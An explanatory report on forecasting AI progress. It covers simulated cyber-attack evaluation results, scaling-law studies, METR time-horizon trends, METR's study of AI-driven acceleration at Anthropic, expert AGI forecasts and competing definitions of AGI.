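Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 97% increases the chance of completing all 32 steps about 11-fold, from about 3% (0.9<sup>32</sup>) to about 38% (0.97<sup>32</sup>). The average number of steps completed only slightly more than doubles.

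The UK government's AI Security Institute has a test with this structure, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

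The number of completed attempts is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Each model made ten attempts, and if they were equally good, Mythos Preview would still get all three successes about one time in ten. The average number of steps uses information from every attempt, including the failures.

The simple formula only roughly fits these results. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step, so it should have finished about 2 of its 10 attempts. Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to nearly 98%, so it should have finished 4 or 5 of its 10. With so few attempts, the shortfalls could be chance, or some steps could be much harder than others and models tend to get stuck there. The formula also doesn't account for a model retrying a failed step until it runs out of budget. Counting steps can therefore show that models are getting closer to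 finishing a task, but not exactly when one will finish it.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both simulations are easier than attacks on many real networks because the models start with access to the network, nobody defends it, and triggering security alerts has no consequences.

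### Three tests of predictability

Three recent studies examined how well researchers can predict benchmark results from loss or computation. They reached quite different conclusions.

| Study | Models | What the researchers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Existing small models from two earlier studies | Whether task scores follow a simple curve in the loss | 18 of 46 tasks did |
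| Krajewski and colleagues, 2025 | Their own models, all with the same design | Whether accuracy follows a simple curve in computation | Average error of about 2 percentage points |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Thousands of models from many developers | Whether the best accuracy at a given computation stays the same over time | Stable on 4 of 6 benchmarks |

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved along a smooth curve that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

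The trend on the same task could also differ between studies. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two studies shared and showed three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The first study had used fewer answer options, among other differences. On the reading test BoolQ, one study appeared to show no trend, but only because its models' losses were too similar for a trend to be visible.

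Even the choice of text used to measure the loss mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4 when researchers measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. These results come from relatively small models, with none above a billion parameters in one of the two studies. They show that researchers have to check each curve, but they don't show that larger models are equally irregular.

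Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, skipped the loss and related accuracy directly to computation. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For a fixed ratio of data to parameters, they used the formula

−ln *Q* = *K* / *C*<sup>γ</sup>

where *Q* is accuracy, after an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and *K* and γ differ between benchmarks. If γ is 0.2 and a small model scores 5%, successive tenfold increases in computation raise accuracy to 15%, 30%, 47%, 62% and 74%. The gains are largest in the middle, so the curve is S-shaped.

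Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to smaller models and predicting the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. On ARC-Challenge, one of the two-step versions fitted the smaller models better than a more flexible direct formula but predicted the larger ones less accurately, which shows that a close fit to existing models doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

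This is good evidence for short extrapolations, here by a factor of 6.7, within one series of models. The largest models were trained with about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, 250 times fewer than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI has reported a longer extrapolation, in which it predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation. Performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models got larger.

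When estimating the formula, Krajewski and colleagues also left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those results were too noisy. Their method can predict how an ability grows once it is visible, but the test doesn't show that it can predict when a new ability will appear.

Zhang and colleagues asked what accuracy a developer can hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. They collected scores for about 5,000 models and tested some 2,400 more. These models had also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason, for example. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with the same pretraining computation exceed. They used this boundary instead of the highest score because a few unusual models could distort the maximum. For models pretrained with 10<sup>24</sup> calculations,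 the boundary was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 42% on the science test GPQA.

To test whether the boundary was stable over time, Zhang and colleagues divided part of the data into four periods, the last three about three months each. They estimated the boundary in one period and checked it in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. More models than expected exceeded it on difficult mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The boundary also generally held for the additional models, some released as late as March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

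An error of 2 points can mean that 4% of new models exceed the boundary, twice the intended 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computation. The checks between periods also used only new models within the earlier models' range of computation. They show that the relationship between computation and accuracy was fairly stable for existing sizes, but they don't test predictions for larger models.

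### Why the studies disagree

The two studies disagree partly because they define predictability differently. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a straight line after a simple transformation and counted a sharp S-shaped rise as irregular, because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula that allows for an S-shape, chose popular benchmarks, and left out results close to chance. A task on which small models show no progress would therefore count against predictability in the first study but contribute little or nothing to the estimates in the second.

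Krajewski and colleagues controlled the design, settings and data, so their models differed mainly in scale. This makes the effect of computation easy to see, but the curve applies only to models trained in the same way. When they trained a similar series on web text alone, their formula still worked for general questions, but the models scored at chance on mathematics and programming. In a collection of models from different developers, two models with the same training computation may have learned from very different data. An average curve can therefore predict a particular model's performance poorly, even if each developer's models improve smoothly.

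Another difference is that Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining, whereas the models people use have nearly always had post-training as well. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds and found that models straight after pretraining were already close to the upper boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge. On mathematics and following instructions they were far below it, so post-training had much more influence on those scores.

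Zhang and colleagues estimate that the upper boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on difficult mathematics problems between the earliest and latest models in their data. A forecast based on size alone would have missed nearly all of the rise. Contamination may explain some of it. They found no clear evidence of inflated scores on a newer mathematics test, AIME 2025, but couldn't rule out a modest effect. Their method also could not detect inflation in the older test they used for comparison.

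On MMLU-Pro, the estimate for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 15% to 52%, even though the boundary for a given amount of computation was stable. Both can be true if developers trained the later models on more text, which takes more computation without adding parameters. Forecasts based on computation account for this extra training, unlike forecasts based on the number of parameters.

The two versions of Mythos Preview show how hard it is to predict the performance of leading models. Between the institute's two reports, the completion rate on the 32-step simulation rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 without the release of a new model. If both versions share the same pretraining, a formula based on pretraining computation would have predicted no change.

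A developer that keeps its methods fixed can therefore forecast the average accuracy of a somewhat larger model quite well, especially on tests of knowledge. Forecasts for mathematics and long tasks also need a measure of the training done after pretraining. Without one, an outsider can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from scale and how much from better training, or how far either will continue.

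## Extending capability trends into the future

Forecasters outside the AI companies rarely know how a developer trained its models, so many of them plot test results against release dates and extend the line. METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which gives the formula

*h*(*t*) = *h*<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon today, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. Solving for *t* gives the wait until the horizon reaches a length *h*:

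*t* = *d* · log<sub>2</sub>(*h* / *h*<sub>0</sub>)

The answer depends mostly on the doubling time, and published estimates of it range from about 3 to 7 months.

### Published doubling times

Kwa and colleagues made the first estimate, 207 days. METR repeated the calculation in January 2026 with its larger suite, TH1.1. According to press accounts, the estimate in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues is 3.6 months. The table also includes the estimate by Liu and colleagues and the rate calculated earlier from OpenAI's records of real research tasks.

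| Doubling time | Growth per year | Period | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 times | 2019 to early 2025 | METR's first suite, 170 tasks |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times | 2019 to 2025 | TH1.1, 228 tasks |
| About 6 months | 4 times | Not comparable | Liu and colleagues, with human times inferred from AI results |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times | Since 2023 | TH1.1 |
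| 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 times | Since 2024 | TH1.1 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | Update of November 2026 | METR's new suite, with estimated human times for the longest tasks |
| About 5 months | 5 times | March to October 2026 | OpenAI's agents on real research tasks, 50% success |

The three TH1.1 estimates use the same tasks and differ only in which models they include. Starting the fit later gives a faster rate because recent models improved faster, but it also leaves fewer models to fit. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR had only six data points when it first suggested a speed-up in 2024.

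When a trend is measured over a short period, an error in one time horizon can change the estimated growth rate a lot. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. If METR's estimated human times for its longest tasks are twice as long as they should be, one of those doublings isn't real, and the true doubling time for that year is 5.1 months. ErnestScribbler showed in a reanalysis that errors affecting all tasks equally hardly change the doubling time.

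The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam estimates that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, which implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. This is only a partial check, because his estimate comes from METR's results.

### From a working week to a working year

Press accounts of the November update suggest that the best models have a horizon of 40 hours. If that is right, the horizon would have to grow 50-fold to reach a 2,000-hour working year, which would take 5.6 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 50). If Naam's 33-fold gap between tests and real work stayed constant, it would add another five doublings.

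| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| On METR's kind of task | 20 months (mid-2028) | 38 months (early 2030) |
| On real work, with a constant 33-fold gap | 38 months (early 2030) | 73 months (late 2032) |

The starting horizon affects the dates less than the growth rate does. If today's horizon is really 20 hours, the dates in the left column move back by 3.6 months, while switching between the two rates moves the first date by 18 months. Requiring 80% success adds about 8 months at the faster rate if the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, but on OpenAI's real tasks the 80% horizon barely grew between March and October.

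The calculation also assumes that doubling the task length is as hard a step for AI at 2,000 hours as at 20. METR has not timed anyone on a task that long. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of human time were not equally hard steps for AI even within the existing suite, so the last few doublings could be easier or harder than the earlier ones.

### What could bend the curve

Past data are compatible with several futures. Epoch AI fitted various curves to its index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But curves that steepen over time fitted almost as well on some measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

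Money is the most predictable limit on the growth of time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that training computation had historically grown three- to fourfold a year and that horizons had grown at about the same rate. If that relationship holds, making horizons 50 times longer requires about 50 times the computation, which would take just over three years at 3.5-fold annual growth. If computation only doubled each year, it would take 5.6 years. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts such a slowdown after 2030, when further growth at the current pace would cost trillions of dollars.

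Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than computation, and the post attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could expand it cheaply. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. The post therefore predicts that horizons will return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

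There is no such slowdown so far in the reported doubling time of 3.6 months. The trend at 80% success was less clear. Commenters on the post noticed that the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier, slower growth after OpenAI's o3. One added that some METR staff suspected measurement noise in the recent 50% figures.

The main source of progress may also have shifted away from pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's internal figures for pretraining loss. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The loss has improved again since GPT-5.3. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects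 that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Reinforcement learning works best on results that a program can check, so a shortage of checkable tasks could slow progress unevenly. Time horizons on METR's tasks might keep doubling while progress on less clearly defined year-long projects falls behind. The trend would then continue but become a worse guide to real work.

AI that speeds up AI research would bend the curve upwards. If each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time that the previous one took, *n* doublings take

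*d*(1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year after 16 months if *r* = 0.9, 20 months if the rate is constant (*r* = 1), and 26 months if *r* = 1.1. At *r* = 0.9, even infinitely many doublings add up to only 36 months, so the pattern would have to break before then. A year of data can't reliably show which value of *r* is right. Three doublings take 10.8 months at a constant rate and 9.8 months at *r* = 0.9, a difference much smaller than the error in a typical horizon estimate.

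Evidence from inside AI companies is valuable. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These answers show how much researchers value the agents, but not how much the agents speed up model improvement.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

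On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of this question. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR interviewed about 15 people and saw staff surveys, headcounts, spending on agents, measures of training efficiency and benchmark scores of unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

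The best-known result is METR's estimate that capabilities have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

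Bot Mutiny reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Drawing also on unpublished evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The simplest reading is that if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR considers this share very uncertain and says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

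The public evidence for the 80% is thin. The timing is consistent with it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and podcasts on AI risk, notes that the acceleration began about when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's speed at a task differs from the company's speed at improving models.

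Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several standard economic models to this figure and found that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

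METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even with full access, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence.

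The result also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below two. According to 80,000 Hours, METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The data are too noisy to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

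### Other explanations for the acceleration

Anthropic may have been catching up with OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in a post written after METR's report, points out that the industry's rate of progress had already doubled in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. On this view, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

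OpenAI's earlier speed-up makes this explanation plausible, because coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused it. The explanation also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. However, 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the finding but was convinced after checking it with public data.

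A single large model could also account for much of the apparent speed-up. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that allowing for the jump reduces the speed-up to a factor of 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's chart as showing a recent Anthropic trend of 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the speed-up. A factor of 1.4 would raise that to 21, so the jump would have to supply the other 8 or so. dprkay's own fit has both a jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before Mythos.

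Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* likewise suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more computation than the trend would predict, though it lacks reliable figures for recent models. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. METR saw Anthropic's computing data and ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause, which counts against this explanation, but outsiders can't check how METR treated Mythos.

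In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that AI helped enough to explain Mythos. Anthropic's researchers had said that the previous model, Opus 4.6, roughly doubled their productivity, but METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate such gains. His argument concerns Mythos's development in early 2026, so it is little guide to how much AI was contributing by October.

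Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that benchmark scores were the main part of its case that Anthropic let it publish. If so, objections to the chart don't apply to most of METR's case, but outsiders can't judge how strong that part is.

New models should help separate these explanations. If Mythos was a one-off jump, Anthropic's progress should slow again. If the company was catching up, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is the main cause and its contribution keeps growing, the rate should increase further.

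### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts of test results have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests), says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Epoch AI thought some FrontierMath Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades, but models solved them all within about 14 months.

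*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that was outdated within weeks. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, the year's result is near the top of her range.

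People who study AI research also expected a smaller speed-up. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *METR Time Horizons* projected that AI would double the pace of companies' research in early 2028, when horizons would reach about six months. If METR is right about Anthropic, that doubling came more than a year earlier, when horizons were about a week.

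The AI 2027 scenario, a detailed 2025 story of AI taking over its own development, predicted progress that was too fast on one measure and too slow on another. According to Naam, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicted. But the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, calculates that the acceleration METR found puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of it. Before METR's report, Eli Lifland, a member of the project, expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030. He now expects one in 2027.

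Predicted dates for AGI on forecasting sites have also moved later at times. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, the median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The shifts to later dates are a reason not to treat fast progress on tests as equally fast progress towards AGI.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published new forecasts, which thezvi quotes. All the contributors expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's report influenced them more than any other source. Thezvi puts the chance that such a researcher arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

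The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast dates, published in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are more than 20 years later. They are for when AI will outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
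| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median participant gave that an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80%. The institute ran its survey in April and May, before METR's study and the release of most of this year's strongest models.

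The forecasts differ partly because they are about different achievements. A system could take over AI research without being able to replace lawyers or teachers, so the first row describes a narrower achievement than the others. But automating all white-collar work is close to the institute's definition, and the forecasts for these two still differ widely. The AI Futures Project's central estimate is about even odds of automating all white-collar work before 2028, while the institute's experts consider 2050 more typical.

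A slower trend alone can't explain that difference. Horizons would have to double only about every 50 months to reach 2,000 hours in 2050, and that is seven times the longest doubling time METR has measured. Anyone who accepts the 2050 date must expect the trend to break, or think that a year-long horizon on software tasks falls far short of doing every such job. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI research to accelerate and then quickly supply the missing abilities.

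The disagreement about how fast the horizon is growing should be easier to settle. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 530 hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to about 160 hours if it doubled every 6.8 months. To distinguish between these rates, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person one to three months, and would have to time people on them or reliably estimate how long they take.

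## What AGI means and whether the tests cover it

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. The definition also determines which abilities the tests have to cover.

### Five definitions

A history graduate who has never studied tax law can't do a tax lawyer's job today, but she could learn it in a few years. The main definitions of AGI disagree about whether a machine with the same abilities would qualify.

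*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The machine would meet this definition but not the Forecasting Research Institute's stricter one from the previous section, because it couldn't outperform leading tax lawyers.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A machine would qualify if it could learn tax law, and everything else people learn, from about as much experience as people need.

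Google DeepMind has published two frameworks that measure degrees of progress. The first (Morris and colleagues, 2023) defines levels of AGI by how well a system performs compared with people and by the range of tasks it can do. The second, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), compares a system with a sample of adults in ten cognitive faculties.

| Definition or framework | What it measures | Human standard |
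|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ability in ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ability in ten cognitive faculties | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality | Percentiles of human performance |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Efficiency at learning new skills | People who are new to the task |
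| Forecasting Research Institute | Performance in mainly non-physical occupations | The 90th-percentile professional |

Some definitions are commercial. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also earned billions but is not generally intelligent.

### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's scores on different tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

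| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
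| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that a question about Napoleon's South African campaign has a false premise | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
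| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has parts with their own weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points for induction and 1 for adaptation, which covers tasks such as working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback.

Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, because their parameters don't change after training and they don't carry what they learn in one conversation into the next.

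The framework specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework harder to train for, but two graders may reach different totals for the same system. The examples are all in English, and the framework leaves out physical skills.

In August 2026, the project's website (Hendrycks and colleagues) still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published 57% is the score of a model from August 2025. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary engineering could close most of the remaining gaps but that long-term memory needs a breakthrough. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave even odds that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

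### Averages, minimums and profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90%, with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage. They say such a system would have a severely limiting form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

In an average score, strength in one ability makes up for the lack of another. Real systems can also compensate this way to some extent. For example, a model that can process a very long text at once can reread all of a project's code each time instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this expensive and inefficient, and expect it to fail on tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

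The choice between the average and the minimum also depends on the work. If tasks each need one of ten abilities, and are spread evenly across them, a system with nine of the abilities can do 90% of the tasks, which matches the average. If every task needs all ten, the system can do none of them, and the minimum is the better guide.

But under the minimum, a profoundly deaf adult would score zero overall because she would score zero in auditory processing, although she plainly has general intelligence. She could score at most 90% with the average, the same limit as the system without long-term memory. Neither formula shows which missing abilities matter most. Finding out requires evidence of what people or machines can do without each one.

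Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a formula that covers the range between an average and a minimum. For domain scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, it is

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives more weight to the weakest domains. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. A single score of zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one-millionth.

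| Method | Nine full scores and one zero | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 25% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's average is 58% here because Fourati used slightly different published scores. The geometric means depend heavily on the replacement value. Using one-thousandth instead of one-millionth would double them, to 50% and 32%.

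Fourati's final measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support for the measure, because the share of puzzles a model solves and its progress towards AGI are not on the same scale.

The score also depends on how the domains are weighted. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's 57% would fall to 44%.

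Burnell and colleagues avoid these choices by not calculating a total. Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people each system outperforms in each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

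A system below the human median in any of the ten faculties would have a significant weakness. One above the median in all ten could match at least half of the people sampled across the whole range, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems and don't profile a real one.

Being above the median in all ten faculties is a high standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 11 would. A machine could therefore miss this standard and still have a more even profile than most adults.

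### Whether human tests work on machines

A test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists call the condition for comparing two groups measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

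*F* is the distribution of the test score *X*, *ξ* is the test-taker's ability, and *g* is the group. The condition holds if people and machines with the same ability would get the same distribution of scores.

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of visual patterns, can fail to isolate reasoning in AI models. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when given the patterns as images. Given text descriptions instead, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. People with normal sight see the patterns easily, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning. The models' scores on the images also reflected how well they could perceive the patterns.

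The same prompt can measure different things in different AI models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt designed to measure uncertainty in one model may measure another model's policy on refusing requests.

Human tests also rely on correlations between abilities, which may not hold in machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests reveal a lot about a person. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) distinguishes this statistical pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. Whatever causes the pattern in people, it could differ in machines. GPT-5, for example, scored full marks in mathematics but only 4 out of 10 in vision.

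*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the objection to the ten-domain definition. Standardised tests make the procedure repeatable, but validating them on people does not show that they measure the same property in AI systems. Nor does it settle how to make memory, tools and prompts comparable.

Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework measures what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues define the required abilities through tasks. They treat passing any particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient, and they advise graders to rephrase questions or use new ones.

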